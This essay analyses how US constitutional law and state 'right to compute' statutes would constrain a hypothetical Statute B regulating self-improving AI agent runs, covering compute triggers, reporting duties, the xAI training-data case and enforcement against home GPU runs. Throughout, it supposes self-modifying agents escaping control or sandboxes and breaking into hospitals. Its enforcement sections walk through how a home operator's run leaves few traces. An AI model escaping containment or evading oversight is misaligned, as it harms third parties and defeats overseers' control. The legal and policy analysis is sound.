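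Network access is also the trigger closest to speech. In 2010 Lester Packingham, a registered sex offender in North Carolina, thanked God on Facebook after a court dismissed his traffic ticket. The state convicted him under a law that barred registered offenders from social networking sites that minors could join. Nobody accused him of contacting a child. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), all eight participating Supreme Court justices agreed that the law was unconstitutional. The Court assumed the law was content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but found that it burdened far more speech than necessary. Justice Anthony Kennedy described the internet as the most important place to exchange views, and noted that the law might cover even Amazon and the *Washington Post*'s website. He added that a state could pass a narrower law against specific acts, such as using a website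 to contact a minor.

A ban on connecting any self-modifying program to the internet would face the same objection. It would stop an agent from attacking a hospital, but also from looking up facts for the columnist or posting a laboratory's results, and most of the people it restricted would never have harmed anyone. It would also restrict speech more directly than a limit on buying or renting chips, because people read and publish online, while getting chips is at most a step towards speaking, as buying ink was for the Minnesota newspapers.

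The comparison is limited because North Carolina kept Packingham himself off the sites, whereas an operator whose agent is cut off from the network can still open a browser, read anything and publish the results. Under *Vartuli*, the commands that an agent sends to other machines are not protected speech. A court would probably uphold a trigger that applies only while the agent executes code it has changed without review, and that leaves the operator free to pass information in and out by hand. The government would still have to explain why it restricted network access instead of punishing break-ins. Its best answer is that the operator of an escaped agent may not have intended a break-in.

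### Combining the triggers

| Trigger | What officials observe | Who must comply | What escapes | Burden on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud compute | Customers' identities, chips, hours and traffic | Renters, and the companies that supply them | Owned chips, foreign providers, divided runs | Light for billing records; heavy if officials search transcripts |
| Scale | Chips, or operations added up across the loop | Operators of large runs | Small runs, and large ones if the law counts each model separately | Light |
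| Share of compute | Audited labels on a lab's work | A few large labs | Relabelled and outsourced work | Moderate, because officials must classify research |
| Network access | Whether a test program can get a message out | Anyone whose agent is online | Sealed runs of any size | Heaviest, unless the definition is narrow |

None of these triggers is enough alone, but combining them carelessly can make a rule worse. The table below applies three of them to five hypothetical runs, using Statute B's limit as the scale threshold.

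| Run | Rented? | Over 1,000 chips? | Network access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, one GPU at home | No | No | Yes |
| University, eight GPUs, sealed | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up, 900 chips | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large lab, 100,000 chips, sealed | No | Yes | No |
| Large lab, 100,000 chips, online | No | Yes | Yes |

A law that applied only when all three conditions were met would cover none of these runs. If any one condition were enough, it would cover all five, including the university's small, careful experiment. If it required both scale and network access, it would cover only the last run. It would miss the start-up, which has 900 chips and an agent operating freely on the internet, and it would not limit how fast the sealed lab could accelerate.

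The most sensible trigger is one that applies if a run has either large scale or network access. It covers every run except the university's. But the hobbyist and the large lab should not face the same duty. A run above the scale limit could need approval in advance, as in Statute B. A smaller run with network access could be lawful without a permit as long as the operator confines the agent to listed connections and can stop it. The legislature could still use cloud records as evidence by letting investigators ask a provider how many chips the start-up rented and whether its firewall was on.

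The two duties belong in separate sections of the statute, with a clause that keeps each in force if a court strikes down the other. The network rule is more likely to fail, and a 100,000-chip run should still need approval if a court rejects that rule under *Packingham*.

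## Reporting duties: how a rule on running can still compel speech

Before approving a 100,000-chip run, an official needs to know how many chips it will use, what the agent may change and how a person would stop it. Usually only the operator knows this, and a law that makes the operator report it compels speech. The First Amendment protects a right to keep silent as well as a right to speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), for example, the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering up the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. A court could therefore strike down the rule's monthly reporting requirement even if it rejected a lab's argument that running a loop is speech.

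### When a business has to state facts

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone must say. Commercial speech, whose core example is advertising, gets less protection, and courts use two less demanding tests for it.

The easier of the two tests comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but left out that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), most disclosure laws survive once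 a court applies this test. Commercial disclosures that don't qualify face intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary.

The word "uncontroversial" became much more important in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centres' own services and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Ninth Circuit has since rejected a cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about whether a self-improvement loop could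 escape human control, so a court could reject a required warning about that risk for the same reason.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The trial court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court held that the reports were not commercial speech, because a company would have to restate its policies in the state's terms and so take a position on each category. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, though it suggested that California could make a platform publish the policies it already had.

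A reporting duty can compel speech even when the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court considered a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their services posed to children. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the reports went to the state in confidence. The judges disagreed and applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to give opinions about what might harm a child.

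### xAI and the list of datasets

California's AB 2013 is the first serious test of these rules on an AI company. Since 1 January 2026, it has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the training data. The law blog post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. A developer must describe the datasets' sources or owners, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, roughly how many data points they contain, and what types of data points these are. It must say whether the datasets include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether it bought or licensed them. It must also say how and why it cleaned the data, when it collected the data and first used them, and whether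 it used synthetic (software-generated) data.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a partial disclosure the next day. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes its complaint that the statute "hands competitors a roadmap" for building models like its own.

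On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had standing, partly because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports. On the First Amendment, he reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they helped people choose between models. A buyer might want to know whether a model had been trained on medical data. xAI argued that the law's real aim was to remove bias and so influence its models' output. Bernal found no such aim in the statute, and noted that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

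The judge applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two tests for commercial speech. He was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. He thought it was too early to know whether the summaries would help consumers much or whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

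xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief from May, which argued that California had defended the law only by pointing to "consumer curiosity", an interest too weak to justify compelled speech, and that Bernal had speculated about what the state might prove later. In July California replied that the disclosures were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

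Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which opposes xAI, describes more of the company's argument. xAI contends that the summaries do not propose a sale, that it has no economic motive to publish them, and that the questions about the "intended purpose" of its data resemble those in *X Corp.* The brief answers that tobacco companies have no motive to print health warnings either, and compares the summaries to a list of ingredients. It adds that xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients when arguing that the data were a trade secret.

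California probably has the better case on most of the twelve topics. The number of data points in a dataset is a fact, and xAI can state it without adopting anyone's vocabulary. The brief is also right that Bernal's choice of test is hard to reconcile with *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* extends beyond preventing deception. The questions about purpose are somewhat more open to challenge because xAI must give reasons to answer them.

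Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a much wider effect on current and future disclosure laws. That could happen if the judges narrowed the definition of commercial speech. But the judges could also decide very little, because xAI is challenging the statute only as it applies to xAI and the appeal concerns a preliminary order.

### Ordinary paperwork

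Defenders of an execution rule reply that governments regulate conduct by keeping records of it, and that nobody thinks a tax return is a free-speech issue. The First Circuit took roughly this view in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005). It pointed to "literally thousands" of similar duties, such as reporting chemical spills, transport accidents and corporate losses, and said it was a mistake to think that each needs extensive First Amendment analysis.

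The most careful treatment of compelled reporting is the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report to a state department when a drug costing at least $100 a month rises in price by 10% or more in a year. They must give their costs, revenue, profit and the factors behind the increase. The department publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Judge Lucy Koh, writing for two of the three judges, set out two ways to review such a law. The drug companies' approach applies strict scrutiny to every compelled report unless it counts as commercial speech. Oregon's approach applies strict scrutiny only if the report forces someone to make a political or ideological statement.

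Koh preferred Oregon's approach and read *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* as cases about forced opinions. She did not have to choose, because the Oregon reports were commercial speech, since they concerned products on sale, and the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought that explaining a pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech and that this part of the law failed strict scrutiny.

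The choice Koh left open matters a great deal for self-improving agents, because a lab's internal run is not for sale and a confidential report about it does not inform consumers. Under the drug companies' approach, the report could face strict scrutiny even if it contained only numbers. Koh noticed the same oddity in the tax form on which charities report their finances, which would probably face strict scrutiny under that approach because charities are not selling anything.

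A reporting duty attached to a rule on running AI agents has a better justification than the dataset summaries required by California's AB 2013. An official enforcing a cap on self-improvement needs the number of chip-hours to know whether a lab has complied, whereas California has to explain what consumers will do with the summaries.

The Supreme Court may settle the matter. The drug companies have asked it to review the Oregon ruling, and Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that on 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Court hears 70–75% of the cases in which it makes this request. Morgan, a lawyer who opposes Oregon's law, overstates its effect when he compares it to corporate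 espionage. Companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by the time of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and Oregon had not published any of the items they covered. His more serious objection, taken from a brief that xAI filed in the case, is that if a state may demand whatever consumers might find interesting, it is hard to see any limit on what it may demand.

### Three duties, from safest to riskiest

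**Logging operations** is the reporting duty least likely to count as compelled speech. A statute could require the operator's software to record how many chips each run uses, when it starts and stops, and which files the agent changes, and require the operator to keep the log for inspectors. The software writes the entries, so nobody at the company has to choose words or endorse anything. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit held that a lawyer who had to report clients' cash payments to the tax authorities was not being made to spread a message, and a log of chip use is even less like a message than those reports.

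The risk grows if the log includes what people wrote. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state, because it burdened freedom of association. A log that stored customers' conversations, as Dean and Larsen propose where contracts allow it, could prompt a similar claim. The statute should require a record of what the agent changed, without the conversations.

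**Telling a regulator in confidence how a lab divided its computing power** carries a moderate risk. The nearest precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the D.C. Circuit applied something close to rational-basis review to investment managers' confidential reports of their holdings. The weak point is the labels. A form that asks how many hours went to "safety research" makes the lab classify its own work in the state's terms, and its lawyers would cite *X Corp.*

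The drafter can avoid much of this by asking labs for facts and leaving the classification to officials. The hypothetical lab with a 20% cap had relabelled 6 million chip-hours of agents' experiments as safety research. A better form would ask how many chip-hours the project used, whether it changed a model's training procedure, and whether a person reviewed each change. The lab would answer "6 million, yes, no", and an official would decide whether the work counted towards the cap. This would also make it harder for the lab to disguise the work by relabelling it. The statute should exempt the reports from public-records requests, because a competitor might otherwise use one to obtain them.

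**Publishing a monthly assessment of risk** is the duty most open to a compelled-speech challenge. It would make a lab tell the public how likely its own agents are to escape control, which is a prediction on a disputed subject and may contradict what the lab says elsewhere. *NetChoice* is nearly a direct precedent against it. The state could reply that safety is a feature of the product, but this argument is weaker when nobody outside the lab can use the model yet. The monthly reports in Becker's bill would be easier to defend because they concern the use of computing power, though the public version would be legally riskier than the confidential one.

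Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to a product where possible, and not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. A lab could publish the number of unreviewed runs, the containment tests it performed and any escapes, without having to interpret them. The legislature could also have the regulator publish the assessment. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court held that North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached charities, but said the state could collect the figures and publish them itself.

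A form limited to figures would leave out the judgment of the engineers running a loop, who may become worried before any figure changes. A statute could invite them to add their own assessment, but requiring it would bring back the compelled-speech problem in *NetChoice*.

These changes would fit into four more clauses of Statute B:

> (5) The operator of an approved run must keep an automatic record of the chips it uses, its start and end times, and each file or model the agent changes. (6) Each month the operator must report to the Office the chip-hours used, what the agent was able to change, and whether a person reviewed each change. (7) The Office must keep these reports confidential, and public-records law does not apply to them. The Office may publish combined totals and its own assessment of risk. (8) If a court strikes down any part of clauses (5) to (7), the rest of this statute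 remains in force.

Clause (8) is there because of what happened to Oregon's drug-pricing law. The drug companies' main motion challenged only the duty to explain price increases, but the trial judge struck down the entire list of disclosures, including the drug's name and price. He thought the state had argued too late that the other disclosures could stand alone. An appeals court restored the law eighteen months later.

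## Enforcing a rule on privately owned machines

Officials can enforce Statute B only against operators they can find. A company running 1,000 chips has a building, a large electricity contract and employees who might talk to an inspector. Someone with a graphics card at home leaves far fewer traces, and American law protects homes more strongly than data centres.

Suppose Montana enacted a version of Statute B that covered runs of any size, and a retired engineer in Helena ignored it. She buys a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a card made mainly for video games. She downloads the public code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and an open-weight model, which anyone may download. She edits the code to use her copy of that model instead of renting one, and leaves it running for two weeks.

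### What one graphics card can do

In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight coding model, produces 131 tokens (fragments of words) a second on a single RTX 5090, and that Meta's slightly larger Muse Glimmer produces more than 200. NVIDIA, which makes the card, took these measurements itself, and models may run slower on long files. At 131 tokens a second, the engineer's card could write about 158 million tokens in two weeks, using about $50 of electricity. Zhang and colleagues spent about $22,000 on their two-week experiment, though one card would probably complete fewer rounds.

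She could also have the loop change the model's weights, in addition to rewriting the scaffold. Unsloth Desktop, a free program released the same month, both trains and runs models on a home computer.

The models that fit on a gaming card are not far behind the best commercial ones. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the most capable models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimated that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models of any size were about four months behind the best closed ones, but many of these open-weight models need more memory than a gaming card has.

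If these lags persist, a self-improvement method that needs a leading lab's best model today may work on a home computer within about a year. The lab could still run thousands of copies of its model while the engineer runs one. A limit on large runs would delay hobbyists' access to dangerous methods only if someone also delayed the release of the models.

### What each stage leaves behind

The shop that sold the card has a record of the sale, which police can usually get without a warrant. But the record shows only that she owns a card, as do many gamers, film editors and programmers. If a million people own one and 100 of them run forbidden loops, a list of buyers contains 9,999 innocent people for every offender. People who bought their cards second-hand may not be on any list.

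The websites that host the model and the code can log her account and internet address. But downloading is lawful under Statute B, and judges may be reluctant to let police identify suspects by what they read. In 2000, police in Colorado found a drug laboratory in a trailer, along with two books on making drugs and an envelope from a Denver bookshop. They sought the shop's records to find out whose laboratory it was. In *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), the Colorado Supreme Court refused, holding that the state constitution required police to show a compelling need for records of a customer's book purchases. A request for the names of everyone who downloaded a research group's code would meet a similar objection. The engineer could also avoid the log by copying the files from a friend's drive.

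During the run, the workstation draws about 800 watts at full load, or roughly 270 kilowatt-hours over two weeks. An electric car uses about that much in 900 miles. The power company can see the increase but cannot tell it from the use of a new electric car or more video gaming.

Using her own model removes the most revealing trace, because a loop that uses a rented model sends every prompt to a company that can log it. Her model can run offline. If she leaves the agent online, her internet provider sees which servers it contacts and how much data it exchanges, but encryption usually hides the contents. Constant activity is not suspicious either, since NVIDIA recommends its small desktop AI computer for agents that run day and night, and Perplexity, an AI search company, now offers a personal agent for it.

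The run ends with a folder of Python files. Nobody else learns of it unless she tells someone, publishes the files or lets the agent damage another person's computer. Publishing would be lawful, but a post describing 80 rounds of self-modification is good evidence that she ran them. The Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment lets prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove a crime. A ban on running these agents at home would therefore mostly catch hobbyists who share what they find, and it would discourage the rest from publishing, which Statute B's fourth clause protects.

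### Searching a home

In 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps in his Oregon home pointed a thermal imager at it from a car across the street. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the scan was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Under the ruling, the government generally needs a warrant to use a device that is "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could once have learned only by going in.

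The engineer's workstation gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater, so a thermal scan would show little. But *Kyllo* would also apply to a more sensitive device, such as a receiver that detected a graphics card's electrical noise through a wall. Its limit to devices "not in general public use" is a weakness, because thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the ruling's protection would shrink as intrusive devices became more common.

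Records that a company keeps about a home get less protection than the home itself. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit held that a man suspected of growing marijuana had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the power company's records of his electricity use. But in 2018 the Seventh Circuit held that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, because data that detailed can reveal what people are doing indoors. The court allowed the search because the city was running an electricity grid and not looking for criminals, but warned that it might decide differently if the police had easy access to the data. Montana could probably get the engineer's monthly bills with a subpoena, but it would have a much weaker legal case for scanning every household's meter for signs of AI.

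The police would ordinarily need a warrant to enter her house, based on probable cause to believe they would find evidence of a crime. A high electricity bill and a graphics card fall well short of that standard, but a detailed post about her run would probably meet it.

A legislature might try routine inspections instead. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court required a warrant for housing inspections when the occupant objects, but let judges issue one for a whole area without suspicion of any particular home. It allowed this partly because the inspections were not personal and did not seek evidence of crime. Searching someone's computer for an illegal program is personal and does seek evidence of crime, so a court would be unlikely to extend *Camara* to such searches.

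### What the government may forbid at home

Police in Georgia searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal betting, found three reels of film, and arrested him for possessing obscene material. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what to read or watch. Georgia had argued that it needed the ban on possession to enforce its ban on distribution. The Court replied that difficulty in enforcing the distribution ban, even if it existed, would not justify the intrusion. A legislature that banned the possession of scaffolds because it could not detect people running them would be repeating Georgia's argument.

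*Stanley* gives much less protection to the act of running an agent. The Court said that states could still forbid people to keep drugs, guns or stolen goods at home, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed a state to punish the private possession of child pornography because of the harm to children. An agent that can attack other people's computers from someone's home has more in common with these than with the films in *Stanley*.

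Congress probably has the power to regulate the run too. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held that Congress could stop patients from growing marijuana for their own medical use, because home-grown crops, taken together, affect the national market. The engineer's run similarly replaces a model she might have rented. The government's main difficulty is finding out about the run.

### Four responses and their costs

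A legislature could accept the gap, keeping Statute B's threshold of 1,000 chips and leaving the engineer alone. This avoids searches of homes and leaves hobbyists free to publish, so officials can learn from their posts what small loops achieve. But the exempt runs will become more capable each year as models that fit on one card improve. Requiring a review every two years would help, especially if the reviewers ran a standard loop on an ordinary home computer and compared the results with those from earlier reviews.

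The legislature could also punish harm after the fact. If the engineer's agent breaks into a hospital, investigators may be able to use the hospital's logs to trace the attack to her address and establish the probable cause they lacked before. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes reckless damage only if the offender intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, and the engineer may not have intended any break-in. To be sure the law covers her, the legislature would need to create a new offence of recklessly letting a self-modifying agent damage someone else's computer. But the threat of punishment will not deter a person who expects no harm, and a lawsuit will not recover $100 million from a retired engineer. Punishment also comes too late if legislators fear an agent that nobody can stop.

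Regulating chip sellers would work better against secret data centres than against home computers. American pharmacies must check the identity of anyone buying pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy used to make methamphetamine, and must log the sale and limit the amount. Chip sellers could likewise report customers who build up large stocks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That is about 75 RTX 5090s, measured by peak speed in the number format common in training, so the engineer would be far below the limit.

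Chips could be designed to block or slow certain work, but an earlier attempt went badly. In 2021, NVIDIA designed its RTX 3060 gaming card to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve its speed, to discourage miners from buying the card. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining firm could bypass it completely. Mining was comparatively easy to detect because it repeats one distinctive calculation. A self-improving agent uses the card for much the same arithmetic as a chatbot, and the card cannot detect whether a person reviews each change. If the law required chips to report their owners' activity to the government, a court would probably treat the reports as searches of the home. Cards that people already own would also still work as before.

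The last option is to restrict publication, as lawmakers did with DVD-copying programs and files for printed guns. For runs on home machines, the model's weights are a more useful target than the scaffold, because the engineer could rebuild a short loop from a paper but could not train a 27-billion-parameter model on one card in any reasonable time. A limit on releasing weights may also be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on publishing source code. But an American law that stopped Meta from releasing the next Muse Glimmer would not stop Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, or remove existing copies. It would also take private models away from hospitals, law firms and everyone else who wants to keep files off other companies' servers.

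For now, the best of these options seems to be accepting the gap, together with an offence of recklessness and the network rule for small runs. The network rule would be hard to enforce against the engineer in advance, but it would give careful hobbyists guidance and prosecutors a clear standard to apply after an accident. If small loops started to cause serious harm, the choice would change, and a limit on new weights would deserve more attention than searches of homes.

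### Whether the gap makes the rule invalid

A lab challenging Statute B would cite the engineer and argue that, if self-improving agents are so dangerous, the state cannot sensibly let thousands of people run them at home. Lawyers call a law with such a gap underinclusive.

A gap in a law's coverage can suggest that the government's stated reason is not its real one. California banned the sale of violent video games to children but did nothing about equally violent books and cartoons. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law, partly because this gap made it doubt that the state was really trying to protect children from violence. A gap can also make a law ineffective. Federal law once kept alcohol content off beer labels to stop brewers from competing on strength, yet let them advertise it in most of the country. The Court struck down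 the label ban in *Rubin v. Coors Brewing* (1995).

The government's best reply comes from *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015). Florida barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign donations, but let their committees ask and let the candidates write thank-you notes. The Court upheld the rule even under strict scrutiny, because a state need not deal with every part of a problem "in one fell swoop". The Court repeated the point in the TikTok case. If a run is not speech, the government's position is even easier to defend, since *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) lets legislatures regulate ordinary business one step at a time.

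The reply is persuasive for the 1,000-chip threshold. The exemption depends on the size of the run, not on anyone's message, and the state has a legitimate reason to stay out of people's homes. The lab would also be objecting that the statute restricts too few people, when a broader statute would be easier to challenge for restricting too many.

Evidence that hobbyists' agents escape their sandboxes as often as the labs' agents do could still weaken the government's case. A threshold based on chips would then look arbitrary as a way to prevent break-ins, and the government would need the network rule to show that it took small runs seriously.

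An explicit exemption for self-improving agents run at home is legally safer than a ban the state cannot enforce. A ban that covered every home run would not be underinclusive as written, even if officials almost never detected a violation. But if a court found that the First Amendment applied, the ban would still have to meet the requirement in *Turner* that a law restricting speech actually relieve the harm. And if the few people charged were those who had posted their results, they could argue that officials were really punishing them for the posts.

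### Montana's right to compute

The engineer may have a stronger defence in state law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources", which include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. A government restriction on their use for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes this test as strict scrutiny. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April 2025.

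The same rule could therefore pass the federal test but fail Montana's. Under the First Amendment, a court that thought the engineer's run expressed nothing would apply rational-basis review to Statute B, and even a more sympathetic court would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny. The Montana act also protects property, so she could argue that it applies whether or not her run is speech. It expressly covers permits, which are the core of Statute B.

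The act gives four examples of a compelling interest: risk policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, fraud prevention, protection from harmful deepfakes, and control of data-centre nuisances. The list does not mention escaped agents, but it is open-ended, and keeping them out of hospitals and power stations would surely qualify. Slowing AI progress would be harder to defend, because "demonstrably necessary" leaves little room for predictions like those the Supreme Court accepted in the TikTok case. The bill's history does not help the state either. According to MultiState, the original version required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off and return control to people. Legislators removed that duty and kept only the risk policy requirement.

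A 1,000-chip permit rule based on containment might pass this test, but a permit rule for every graphics card probably would not, because the state could protect other people's computers with the milder network rule.

The act's wording gives the state two further arguments. First, the act refers to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The engineer would read this as saying that every such restriction infringes those rights. The state would read it as a condition, so that she must first prove an infringement, and the act would then add much less to the constitution's protections. Second, the act defines a government action as one that restricts the "common or intended use" of a computer. The state could argue that rewriting an AI agent is neither a common nor an intended use of a gaming card, though that argument is getting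 weaker as NVIDIA advertises the same card for coding agents.

### What "lawful" excludes

Montana's act protects computing only for "lawful purposes". If the legislature makes it a crime to run a self-improving agent, the state could argue that the act does not protect an engineer who runs one, because her purpose is no longer lawful.

On that reading the act would protect almost nothing, because any ban would defeat the right simply by existing. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a statute pointless. A more sensible reading asks whether the purpose would be lawful without the restriction the owner is challenging, which would be true of improving a coding agent but not of fraud.

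Barkley and Chinault, who promote these laws at the Abundance Institute, favour something like this reading. They accept that a right to compute does not allow anyone to break existing laws, just as a driver using Google Maps must still obey traffic rules. But their first example of an infringement is a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server or local AI system. That example would make little sense if requiring approval were enough to make the family's computing unlawful.

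The word after "lawful" may also matter. Montana's law refers to lawful *purposes*, and the engineer's purpose, getting a better coding agent, can stay lawful even if the state bans her method. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, a bill pending in the Ohio General Assembly, refers to a person's "lawful use" of computers. A ban makes the use itself unlawful, so the circular argument would be stronger in Ohio.

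### Later legislatures and federal law

Montana's act applies to any law "enacted by a government entity", and it defines "government entity" to include the state and every branch of it. On its face, the act covers laws the Montana legislature passes later. But one legislature generally cannot bind the next by ordinary statute, so a later legislature could repeal the act or begin its own version of Statute B with the words "notwithstanding the Right to Compute Act".

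Without such words, a court would try to give effect to both laws and might read the new one narrowly. The act is therefore strongest against cities, state agencies and careless drafters. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the main clause in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property, which is consistent with the act having limited reach.

The legislature also declared that Montana's constitution already contains a fundamental right to use computers, as part of its protections for property and expression. Courts need not accept that declaration, but if the Montana Supreme Court agreed with it, later legislatures could not override the right by statute. The engineer might have a better argument based on privacy, which the declaration does not mention. Montana's constitution expressly protects individual privacy and allows the state to infringe it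 only for a compelling interest, so the clause is a natural one to invoke for someone running a program in her own house.

None of this would protect her from Congress, because valid federal statutes override state law and the Montana act expressly leaves federal laws unaffected. If Congress enacted Statute B for runs of every size, the engineer could rely only on the federal constitution. Montana could still refuse to help enforce the statute, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Federal agents would find it even harder to detect home runs without the local police.

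### What other states have done

Supporters have tried to spread Montana's approach to other states. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for states, has a *Right to Compute Act* with almost the same wording as Montana's law. Most of the later bills have stalled.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | State and local government | Enacted in April 2025 |
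| Arizona HB 2342 | Cities, towns and counties, for computing in a residence | Enacted in April 2025 |
| Ohio HB 392 | State agencies and local governments, but not the legislature | Approved by a House committee in June 2026; not passed by the House as of August |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | All state and local government, as a constitutional amendment | Rejected by the House in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | Government entities | Passed by the House in March 2026; sent for further study by the Senate in May |
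| South Carolina H 4657 and Virginia HB 1521 | Local governments, at least | Introduced; not advancing in late April 2026 |

Arizona's law deals most directly with homes. The Arizona Legislature's *Prohibition on regulation of using computational power* bars cities and towns from restricting the lawful use of computing power in a residence, and it names AI as one such use. The law does not restrict the state, so Arizona could still enact Statute B, but a city could not pass its own version for home computers.

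Ohio's bill also does not bind the state legislature, but it forbids state agencies to "enforce" any law that restricts lawful computing without a compelling reason. If Ohio later enacted Statute B and told an agency to enforce it, an Ohio engineer could argue that the agency must pass the strict test even though the legislature need not. A court would probably let the newer and more specific statute prevail, but a drafter could avoid the dispute with an express exception.

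Supporters and critics disagree about whom these laws help. The Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) argues that they make legislatures weigh the burdens of new rules and give innovators a way to seek redress. That overstates the Ohio bill, which exempts the legislature and contains no express right to sue. *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026), by LSSC, a group that defends local government, treats the bills mainly as a way for states to stop cities from regulating AI. This fits Arizona and Ohio well but Montana less so, because its act also covers the state.

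New Hampshire came closest to considering a right that a later legislature could not simply override. According to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026), a proposed constitutional amendment would have provided that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Its title did not include the word "lawful". The House rejected the amendment by voice vote. According to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), an ordinary bill then won unanimous support in its House committee, but the Senate set it aside. Even if that bill had passed, the next legislature could have repealed it.
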